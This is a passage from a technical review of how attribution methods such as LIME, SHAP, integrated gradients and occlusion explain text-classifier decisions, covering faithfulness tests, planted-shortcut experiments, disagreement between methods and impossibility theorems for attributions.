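ExpNet's lead partly reflects how many words each method could mark. The established methods had to mark a fixed number per text. For CoLA this was 15, which covers nearly every word in most of the sentences, so these methods found nearly all the human-marked words, but only about 21% of their highlights were correct. ExpNet was not limited to a fixed number. On SST-2 it found 66% of the human-marked words, but only 29% of its highlights were correct, compared with 39% for the best established method. On a measure that uses only the ranking of words, ExpNet came first on SST-2, while some gradient-based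 methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

The figure for random marking on CoLA is also hard to accept. It is higher than the figure for any established method, but marking every word there gives about 0.355, and random marking shouldn't do better than that on average. The paper's detailed figures would make more sense if the random results for CoLA and HateXplain had been swapped. Random marking would then beat nine of the twelve established methods on HateXplain.

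Even a perfect result would only show that ExpNet predicts which words people consider important. It is trained to agree with people, and only on texts the classifier labelled correctly. If a classifier rejects posts because of a dialect word, ExpNet could still highlight the insult a person would have chosen. Mihaila prefers human agreement as a standard because tests that remove words have their own problems, but agreement measures an explanation's plausibility to people rather than its faithfulness to how the classifier decided.

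### Costs and access

Mihaila also timed the methods on the same hardware. The table combines those speeds with the work and access that each method requires.

| Method | Work for a text of n tokens | Access needed | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | n + 1 runs | outputs | – |
| LIME | hundreds or thousands of runs | outputs | 0.12 |
| SHAP | often hundreds or thousands of runs | outputs | 1.07 |
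| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | weights | 0.20 |
| Relevance propagation | one run and one modified backward pass | weights, and rules for each type of layer | 2.87 |
| AttCAT | one run and one backward pass | weights and activations | 7.19 |
| ExpNet | one run and a small network | attention weights, and marked texts for training | 13.9 |
| Raw attention | one run | attention weights | 19.2 |

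Integrated gradients took about five seconds per text, compared with about eight for LIME and one for SHAP, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee speed. The number of steps affects speed more. Han and colleagues timed Contrast-CAT separately, and it took about two seconds per text on SST-2.

A single backward pass saves a lot of time on long texts and large models. Achtibat and colleagues note that removing tokens needs at least one run per token but very little memory, while relevance propagation has to store or recalculate the layers' outputs. For a BERT-sized classifier, the time saved is often unimportant. Occlusion needs 201 runs for a 200-token text, which would take two to six seconds at the 36 to 93 texts a second measured for encoders on patents.

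Access is usually the harder constraint. The organisation that runs a fine-tuned encoder normally has its weights and can use every method in the table. An applicant or outside auditor who can only submit texts is limited to removal methods, and someone who receives only a printed heat map can't check the results of any method.

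## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the decision

A heat map is meant to highlight the words that mattered more to the classifier than the rest of the text. Anyone who can run the classifier can test this by changing the highlighted words and seeing how the score changes. The test works for any attribution method, including those that trace the score back through the network. But the result depends on how the tester changes the words, and most research on testing explanations concerns that choice.

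### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

Suppose a heat map of the reference "never missed deadlines" highlights only "never". The tester can remove that word and see how much of the score disappears, or remove everything else and see how much remains. Hase and colleagues use the standard names for these measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

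sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the highlighted words)

Here f is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a low value means that the words are sufficient.)

If the classifier has two classes and the earlier scores are the log-odds of "reliable", the probability of "reliable" is 0.88 for the full reference. It falls to 0.17 without "never", so comprehensiveness is 0.71. With only "never", it is 0.40, so sufficiency is 0.48. Removing "never" therefore changes the decision, but the classifier also needs other words from the reference to reach it.

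| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| missed | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| deadlines | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| never missed | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Two of these results could mislead a tester. As with occlusion, "never missed" gets a lower value than "never" alone, because removing both words leaves only the harmless "deadlines". "Deadlines" is also the most sufficient single word, although it does not indicate reliability. The empty text already has a probability of 0.5, so highlighting nothing gives a sufficiency of 0.38. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an empty text.

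Redundant evidence is sufficient but not necessary, the opposite of "never". In the film review where either "brilliant" or "moving" is enough for the full score, a map that highlights only "brilliant" has a sufficiency of 0, because the word alone keeps the full score, and a comprehensiveness of 0, because "moving" keeps the full score when "brilliant" is removed. Measuring only comprehensiveness would miss the contribution of "brilliant", as occlusion does.

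For longer texts, the tester ranks the words by their heat-map values and selects a fixed share from the top. Hase and colleagues remove the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to test comprehensiveness, keep the same shares to test sufficiency, and average the results. The results therefore depend only on the ranking. Two maps that rank the words identically get the same result, even if one gives "never" a value of 3.6 and the other gives it 1.3.

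Whether 0.71 is high depends on the effect of removing other words. For a text of forty words with four highlighted, the tester can draw 100 random sets of four words and remove each set separately. If removing the highlighted words lowers the probability more than 95 of the 100 random removals do, the classifier is clearly more sensitive to those words than to a typical set of four.

Beating a random selection of words is only weak evidence that the highlighted words drove the decision. Many words in an English sentence are articles, prepositions and other function words, so a program that highlighted nouns and adjectives without consulting the classifier might also beat random selection. Zafar and colleagues found that even explanations of a classifier with random upper layers beat it. The comparison is stricter if the random sets contain only words of the same kind as the highlighted ones,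 such as adjectives when the map highlights adjectives.

### Masked text is unlike the training text

The classifier learned from complete references, so a text with half its words masked is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts it learned from. So is a reference reduced to the word "never", which no employer would write. The score of such a text may fall because evidence was removed or because the text has become strange. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, in work on image classifiers.

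Hase and colleagues think the objection needs a better argument. When a tester masks some words and a finished model's score falls, the masking certainly caused the fall. But people expect the size of the fall to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike that data it also reflects the random seed and other accidents of training.

In their example, a developer fine-tunes a BERT classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary. A word's attribution is its score minus the score of the mask token, which never occurs in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the mask token happens to get a probability of 0.5 for "positive" after one training run and 0.8 after another. If both models give "good" 0.95, the word's attribution is 0.45 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, though both learned the same thing about "good".

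When Hase and colleagues also trained their classifiers on partly hidden texts, many comprehensiveness scores fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best word sets found by random search averaged 0.56 with ordinary classifiers and 0.32 with the specially trained ones. The researchers think it is easier to find words whose removal pushes an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. A high score on an ordinary classifier may therefore partly reflect how poorly the model handles missing words.

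The ranking of the established methods was more robust. LIME scored better than integrated gradients on both measures and all five datasets in the main results, with either kind of training. However, LIME has an advantage in such tests because it builds its explanations from partly masked texts, which the tests also use.

### Why masking scores can't rank classifiers

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) shows why it doesn't work to use masking tests, as some researchers have, to decide which of two classifiers is easier to interpret. The paper's procedure masks words in order of attribution, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changes. The fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words masked by then, so a high score means that masking a few words was enough to change the decision.

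They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks, with integrated gradients as the attribution method. On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or acceptable, the classifiers had similar F1 scores (90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa), but BERT's fidelity score was 30.4 and RoBERTa's was 11.8. RoBERTa kept its original decision for 86% of the comments however many words the researchers masked, compared with 9% for BERT. On tweets about climate change, RoBERTa had the higher fidelity score, 72.2 compared with 67.8 for BERT.

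About 91% of the Wikipedia comments were inoffensive. Masking words in a polite comment doesn't make it toxic, so a classifier is right to keep its decision, but each comment where it does so gets the worst possible fidelity score. The same problem will arise wherever one class means the absence of something, such as "no fraud" or "no disqualifying statement", so testers should report results for each class separately.

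Masking more words can also move the score in an unexpected direction. One positive film review contained the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words". When Crothers and colleagues masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the probability of "positive" fell from 0.991 to 0.717. When they had masked everything except "words", the probability rose to 0.948. The map had highlighted the words with the largest effect, but it failed the test because the decision never changed.

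Crothers and colleagues also compared the classifiers' internal vectors for full and masked texts. The film review sentences averaged about twelve tokens, and masking only two moved the vectors far from those of ordinary sentences. They still consider masking scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same classifier. If a supplier's classifier scores higher than a competitor's, this shows only that the two respond differently to masking, not that the supplier's is more explainable.

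### Retraining with the words removed

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy was to train a new model on texts that already have the gaps. The procedure, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for all the training and test texts.
2. Mask the highest-ranked words in every text, for example the top 10%.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
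4. Do the same with randomly chosen words, and compare the two accuracies.

The classifier was trained on text with gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar input. If masking the highlighted words lowers accuracy more than masking random words does, the highlighted words contained information about the label that the remaining words couldn't replace.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the explanation may still be right. If the original model relied on "brilliant" and the tester masks it everywhere, a new model trained on the masked text can learn to use "moving" and be just as accurate. A later version of the test recomputes the attributions after each round of masking, so that "moving" can be masked in the next round.

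*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) lists further drawbacks of ROAR. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it can leak the correct label, because the choice of words to mask may reveal the class. It also tests a different model from the one that made the decisions. ROAR can therefore help a developer choose an attribution method for a task, but it can't establish why the deployed classifier rejected a particular application.

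### Training the classifier to handle gaps

Madsen and colleagues avoid needing a second model by fine-tuning the original one to handle masked text. They leave half the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They tried this with the base and large versions of RoBERTa on sixteen datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked texts, although training could take about twice as long.

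They then check whether the model treats the masked texts as ordinary by comparing its internal vectors for these texts with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. Only the specially trained models passed consistently. Passing means that the statistical test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the inputs are ordinary.

The faithfulness test masks the top-ranked tokens, recomputes the attributions, masks the next ones, and repeats this until every token is masked. The score is the area between the model's performance curves under random masking and under this procedure. A score of zero means the attribution is no better than chance. The table gives scores for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the film review sentences, and on bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task.

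| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, sign ignored | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Length of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Much of the difference on SST-2 comes from whether a method accounts for the sign of its attributions. A method that ignores the sign may rank strong evidence against the predicted class near the top, and masking that evidence raises the class's score instead of lowering it. Madsen and colleagues concede that comparing signed with unsigned methods may be unfair. Occlusion and the search also use masking to compute their rankings, and the search optimises the quantity that the test measures.

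Like the training that Hase and colleagues propose, this has to happen before the classifier goes into use. An organisation buying or building a classifier could require this step, which would add little work beyond the longer training.

### Replacing words with natural alternatives

A tester can check a finished model by replacing the highlighted words with others that make a natural sentence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, 2024) automate this with a second language model, the editor, which they train to fill gaps so that a text fits a given label. They mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest and have the editor fill them to change the classifier's decision. If the decision stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. With a better attribution method, the editor should need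 to change fewer tokens.

They fine-tuned one version of Gemma, a generative model with two billion parameters, for the task and prompted a general instruction-following version. They counted a changed text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of ordinary sentences. On SST-2, inserting the token for unknown words made over 97% of the texts out-of-distribution for the prompted model, compared with between 1% and 11% when the editors changed the texts.

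For the fine-tuned model, the figure was below 3% with every kind of replacement, including masks and deletions. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh describe fine-tuned classifiers as more resilient to the problem, but they also cite research showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise unusual text. The low figure may therefore mean that the fine-tuned model had become poor at recognising such text. It doesn't outweigh the evidence from internal vectors and from retraining.

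With the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, these were the average percentages of tokens masked before the decision changed or the limit was reached:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
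| Random ranking | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than chance, but this result applies only to the settings tested. The test ran integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and only five steps, whereas 20 to 300 are usual. The 50% limit also compresses the scale, so differences of a point or two on AG News mean little.

A pass shows that natural changes to the highlighted words can reverse the decision. This is closer to what a person affected by the decision would want to know than the effect of masking those words. But passing also depends on the editor's skill. As Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge, an editor may find a shortcut that changes the decision for reasons unrelated to the original text. The test also favors words that are easy to replace with their opposites, such as "good", over equally important evidence spread across a whole clause.

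### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some tests use the attribution values as well as the ranking. They keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to between 0 and 1, and measure how much the model's output changes. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that these tests are flawed because when a method gives every token a high value, the test keeps more of the text and the output stays closer to the original.

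On IMDB reviews, random attributions kept an average of 80 words, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. On the version of the test that corresponds to sufficiency, random attributions scored 0.132 and none of the established methods scored above 0.089, so random attributions would look better than all six if these results were taken at face value.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's values to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose one method gives three words the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. Taking the square root of the second method's values makes the two sets of values identical. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%.

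After this correction, keeping more words can no longer improve the score, which removes one obstacle to fair comparison. The texts are still unnatural and out of distribution, because the test replaces the vectors of dropped tokens with zeros.

### Planting a shortcut

All these tests infer from a change in the score which words must have mattered. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead arrange for the right answer to be known in advance:

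1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set the labels to match it. Add these copies to the original data.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should be almost always right and the second should do no better than guessing.
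5. Explain the first classifier's decisions on these texts, and count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step makes the answer trustworthy. In the experiments, the BERT classifiers trained on mixed data labeled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, while those trained on the original data labeled 50% correctly. Apart from the planted tokens, the new texts therefore contained nothing useful for predicting the label, so the classifiers trained on mixed data must have used those tokens. Their accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.6 points or less.

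Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in film review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the second, two tokens determined the label only if both were present. In the third, both tokens were present and their order determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicted the label by itself.

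The table gives precision for BERT, measured as the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. This counts the top token when the shortcut is a single token, and the top two otherwise. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
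| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Average of the gradient's coordinates | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |

LIME almost always identified a single token but often missed one token of a pair, so a method that passes the easy test may fail a slightly harder one. Small settings affected the results as much as the choice of method. The first and last rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce a vector to one number. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients from the mask token to zeros lowered single-token precision from 0.71 to 0.29 on the film review sentences, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

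The results don't carry over to other kinds of model. With an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, and gradient length had a precision of only about 0.5 for most two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once and did not test SHAP or relevance propagation.

The length of the gradient came first here but near the bottom in the masking test by Madsen and colleagues. It measures how sensitive the model is to a token, not whether the token raises or lowers the score. That is enough to find a planted token, but lowering the score by masking requires separating evidence for the class from evidence against it. A developer hunting for shortcuts in a BERT classifier therefore has good reason to start with the length of the gradient, while someone explaining to an applicant which sentences counted against them needs a signed method,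 which makes that separation.

Planted shortcuts are also more clear-cut than real ones. The planted tokens were new to the model's vocabulary and predicted the label perfectly, whereas a real shortcut, such as "Flemish" in the news and opinion articles, is an ordinary word that only makes one label more likely. A method's failure to find a planted token is therefore a strong reason to distrust it, but success is weaker evidence that it would find a subtle shortcut.

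### Comparing highlights with those of people

Many datasets include words that people have marked as justifying the label. Agreement between these words and the highlighted ones measures the explanation's plausibility, but the classifier may have used something else.

Bastings and colleagues mention a clear example of a shortcut, found by other researchers. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". If a person marks "lifeless" and "badly acted" in such a review, a faithful explanation highlights "3 out of 10" and scores zero for agreement with that person, while an explanation that highlights "lifeless" scores well and hides the shortcut. High agreement is therefore misleading when a classifier relies on a shortcut, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

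Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh prefer to test faithfulness on datasets without human highlights, so that human intuition can't influence the evaluation. Human highlights are useful once other tests have shown that an explanation is reasonably faithful. If the explanation then disagrees with the highlights, this suggests that the classifier relies on different words than people do, which is a reason to look for a shortcut.

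### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these results come from BERT and RoBERTa, usually the smaller versions, on English texts with two or a few classes. They apply to the many fine-tuned encoders in use, but less directly to large generative models used as classifiers.

Attribution worked less well on prompted Gemma than on fine-tuned Gemma. On SST-2, ranking tokens by gradient length required 41.5% of them, compared with 44.8% for a random ranking. The advantage was three points, down from eleven with the fine-tuned model. On AG News, no method consistently beat the random ranking.

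Huang and Chan tested larger models, Mistral with seven billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with eight and seventy billion, which they prompted instead of fine-tuning. For the largest, they report results for seven attribution methods on three classification tasks. The methods beat random attributions in 18 of the 21 comparisons when the test kept the text that each method marked as important, but in only 8 when it removed that text. Three of those 8 were for Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, and they chose its number of layers for each task using the same measures they used to evaluate it.

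The smaller Llama model did better on an older test, which removes tokens outright and counts changed decisions. All the methods beat random removal there on average. On the corrected test, however, most methods had an advantage on SST-2 only when about 50% to 65% of the words remained. This weakens the case for the usual heat map, which draws attention to a handful of words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the top words were in the wrong order or the models need more context.

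Prompting and fine-tuning may also affect attributions differently, as the two versions of Gemma suggest. Results for a prompted 70-billion-parameter model therefore can't replace tests on a fine-tuned model of that size.

### A test protocol for one deployed classifier

The following steps assume access to the weights and training data. An outside auditor who can only submit texts can still remove, keep and replace words.

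1. Choose the attribution method, its settings, the output to explain and the units before looking at any results.
2. Collect about 300 texts from actual use, with enough from each class and enough close to the decision threshold. Keep the classes separate in all later results.
3. Remove the top 10% and 20% of the units from each text, then keep only those units. Do the same with 100 random sets of equal size, and record how often the highlighted units beat at least 95 of them. This takes about 120,000 runs, or between twenty minutes and an hour at the speeds measured for encoders on patents.
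4. Repeat the comparison with a second way of removing words, for example blocked attention after the mask token. Rely only on conclusions that hold for both.
5. Put random layers on top of the same encoder and run the test again. If the explanations pass equally well, the pass reveals little about what the classifier learned from the labels.
6. Fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained model with planted shortcuts that resemble the suspected ones, including at least one that needs two words. Replace the attribution method if it can't find them.
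7. For each decision that someone disputes, write several natural alternatives to the highlighted passage and record the new scores. If the score hardly moves, check whether another passage supplies the same evidence before presenting the highlighted words as the reason.

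## When methods disagree, and what has been proved

Suppose a classifier rejects a job reference, and an analyst explains the decision with two methods. LIME highlights "often late", while integrated gradients highlights "adequate". Both calculations ran correctly, but the applicant wants to know which phrase mattered. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often methods disagree like this and what people do about it.

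They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw values can't be compared across methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. The data scientists instead compare the top five to ten features and their order and signs.

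### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. They trained an LSTM to sort news sentences into four topics and explained its predictions for 7,600 sentences with six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

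Rank agreement is a strict measure, though. If one method's top four words are A, B, C, D and another's are E, A, B, C, they share three words but none in the same position, so rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement was higher. For example, it was 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input, so even these two closely related methods differed on about four of their top 11 words. Two random rankings of a 44-word sentence would have a feature agreement of 0.25 on average.

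When all the words in a sentence were ranked, LIME's rankings correlated with other methods' rankings at 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4. KernelSHAP used only 500 samples per sentence, so sampling noise may explain some of the difference. The researchers found that more samples hardly changed the attributions, but they measured the distance between the values, which can stay small even when the ranking changes.

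LSTMs are also older than the fine-tuned encoders now in use. The problem seems to persist in those encoders, since You and colleagues found almost no correlation between integrated gradients and occlusion on BERT classifiers.

### How people choose between explanations

In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a network's predictions. The network used seven features to predict the COMPAS score, an American rating of a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it and gradient times input in 7%.

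About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's theory or how recently it had been published. In another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. None of these reasons depends on what the model did. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

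Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, such as a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving it. The other two measured how faithful the explanations were.

### Method, sampling noise or model

Some disagreement would remain even if every calculation were exact, because the methods summarise scores in different ways. In the three-word job reference, occlusion and Shapley values ranked "missed" and "deadlines" differently although they used the same eight scores.

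Sampling noise can make the same method give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained model and the input fixed and ran SHAP five times. Each run drew a new sample of 100 other records to supply values for the features SHAP treats as absent. In their opening example, a model refuses a loan, and one run gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another gives savings, the checking account and credit history.

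That example is more extreme than the average result. On the same German credit data and with the same type of model, the leading feature kept first place in about 96% of runs. But on a larger set of credit records, the leading feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. Judged by the distance between attribution values, the explanations appeared almost completely stable in both cases. When several features have similar values, a tiny change is enough to reorder them. High-confidence predictions did not reliably have stable explanations.

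Making the runs agree doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the sampled records with a few cluster averages, which greatly reduced the differences between runs but changed the comparison that SHAP was making. On the larger credit dataset, the top three features then usually differed substantially from those obtained with all the training records.

All of these data are tabular, including the input to the study's transformer. A text explainer that replaces missing words with a mask token doesn't draw replacements from other records, so it avoids this source of noise. But it still has to sample combinations of words, which is why KernelSHAP runs on the same BERT classifier could produce nearly unrelated rankings in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

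Explanations can also disagree because they come from different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP rankings only for records that all five classified the same way. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

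On census income data, the tree-based model XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor who looked only at the top three features would flag sex as a concern in logistic regression but not in XGBoost, even though both models made the same predictions for the people in this comparison.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the disagreement comes from the type of model and that randomness in training explains none of it. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Retraining XGBoost with a new seed gave identical explanations, but the study reports using XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so changing the seed would have no effect. When the study compared neural networks with each other, 34.4% of the pairs fell below the same threshold. The CamemBERT and RoBERTa experiments also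 showed that seeds matter for text classifiers. The study included no language models and used mostly tabular data, although a dataset with 856 text features had one of the higher disagreement rates, above 60%.

### Why adding up correctly is not enough

Analysts often prefer SHAP and integrated gradients because they provably satisfy certain conditions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these conditions do not make a method reliable for predicting how the model would respond if the input changed, which is a very common use of attributions.

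A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. A linear method can be applied to any kind of model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, but occlusion isn't complete.

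Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. A user wants to know, for example, whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. The user sees only the attribution and has to answer "raise" or "lower". Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model whose output rises, and sensitivity is the same probability for the least favourable model whose output falls. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

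specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

In the worst case, the attribution is no better than guessing. A user who ignores it and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, and a user who always answers "lower" gets 0 and 1.

The proof relies on completeness, which ties the attribution to a baseline that may be far from the input. Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first computes f(x) = x. The second computes 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But if x increases to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.9. Anyone who sees only the attribution must guess "rises" with the same probability for both models, so their probabilities of being right about each model can't add up to more than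 1. Linearity extends the example to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature can have the same attribution in two models that behave differently near the input. Such a pair exists for any input and any two behaviours near it, as long as the baseline reaches beyond that neighbourhood and the models under consideration can form simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size can. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that more of the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that eligibility criteria had no effect.

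The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes inputs that vary continuously. They expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word in a SHAP explanation of a text has only two: present or absent. An invented example with two classifiers shows that a similar problem can still occur.

| Words in the text | Score from classifier A | Score from classifier B |
|---|---|---|
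| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only "prompt" | 0 | 3 |
| only "polite" | 0 | 3 |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1 | 1 |

The two explanations are identical, but deleting "polite" from the full text lowers A's score from 2 to 0 and raises B's from 2 to 3. An applicant could not tell from the Shapley values whether to keep the word.

### Asking the model directly

The plain gradient does distinguish the two one-feature models, because it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, it can also fail.

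Their more general solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the question is whether a feature has any effect within a range of size δ, where an effect counts if it reaches ε. The test tries n random values in the range and reports an effect if the output changes. If the feature has no effect, the test never reports one. If it has an effect, the probability of finding it is at least

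1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each try has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five tries find it with a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

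Questions about text can take less computation to answer. Finding out whether the classifier would still reject a reference without its second sentence takes one more run, and testing twenty specific rewordings takes twenty. The analyst doesn't need a theorem to interpret the results, having tried every case in question. The hard part is choosing a question that matters to the person who will read the answer.

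### "Can fail" is not "always fails"

The theorem concerns the worst case in a large class of models, and attribution methods may work much better on a particular trained classifier. For a linear model, common methods recover the effect of a change exactly. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, integrated gradients with a mask baseline found a single planted token far more often than guessing would. The theorem allows such results but shows that the two conditions alone can't guarantee them, so evidence that a method works has to come from tests on the classifier in question.

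But failures aren't limited to contrived models. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for between 25% and 50% of the curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The researchers did not test text classifiers.

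The theorem is also consistent with the original meaning of the attributions, which divide the difference between two scores but don't predict what an edit would do.

### Stable explanations and useful ones

People who receive an unfavourable decision often want an explanation that provides recourse, meaning that it tells them what they could change to get a better one. Researchers also commonly want explanations to be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both recourse and robustness for every model.

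The argument works even for the function f(x) = x². Suppose people want to raise their score by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Increasing x works for anyone at −0.75 or above, and decreasing it works for anyone at 0.75 or below. A useful attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.75, where only decreasing x works, and positive above 0.75, where only increasing it works. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere from −0.75 to 0.75, and a person at that point gets no advice even though both directions would work. If it jumps, two almost identical people get opposite advice.

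In a small experiment, Fokkema and colleagues used a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave a flat map, which didn't show the user what to change, even though making the background darker could have changed the decision.

Like the result from Bilodeau and colleagues, the theorem proves that some models are problematic, not that all are. Linear classifiers avoid the conflict, and so does any classifier whose accepted inputs form a region without dents or holes. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise in most non-trivial models. When it does, they would give up robustness before usefulness, and they suggest listing several or all of the changes that would work.

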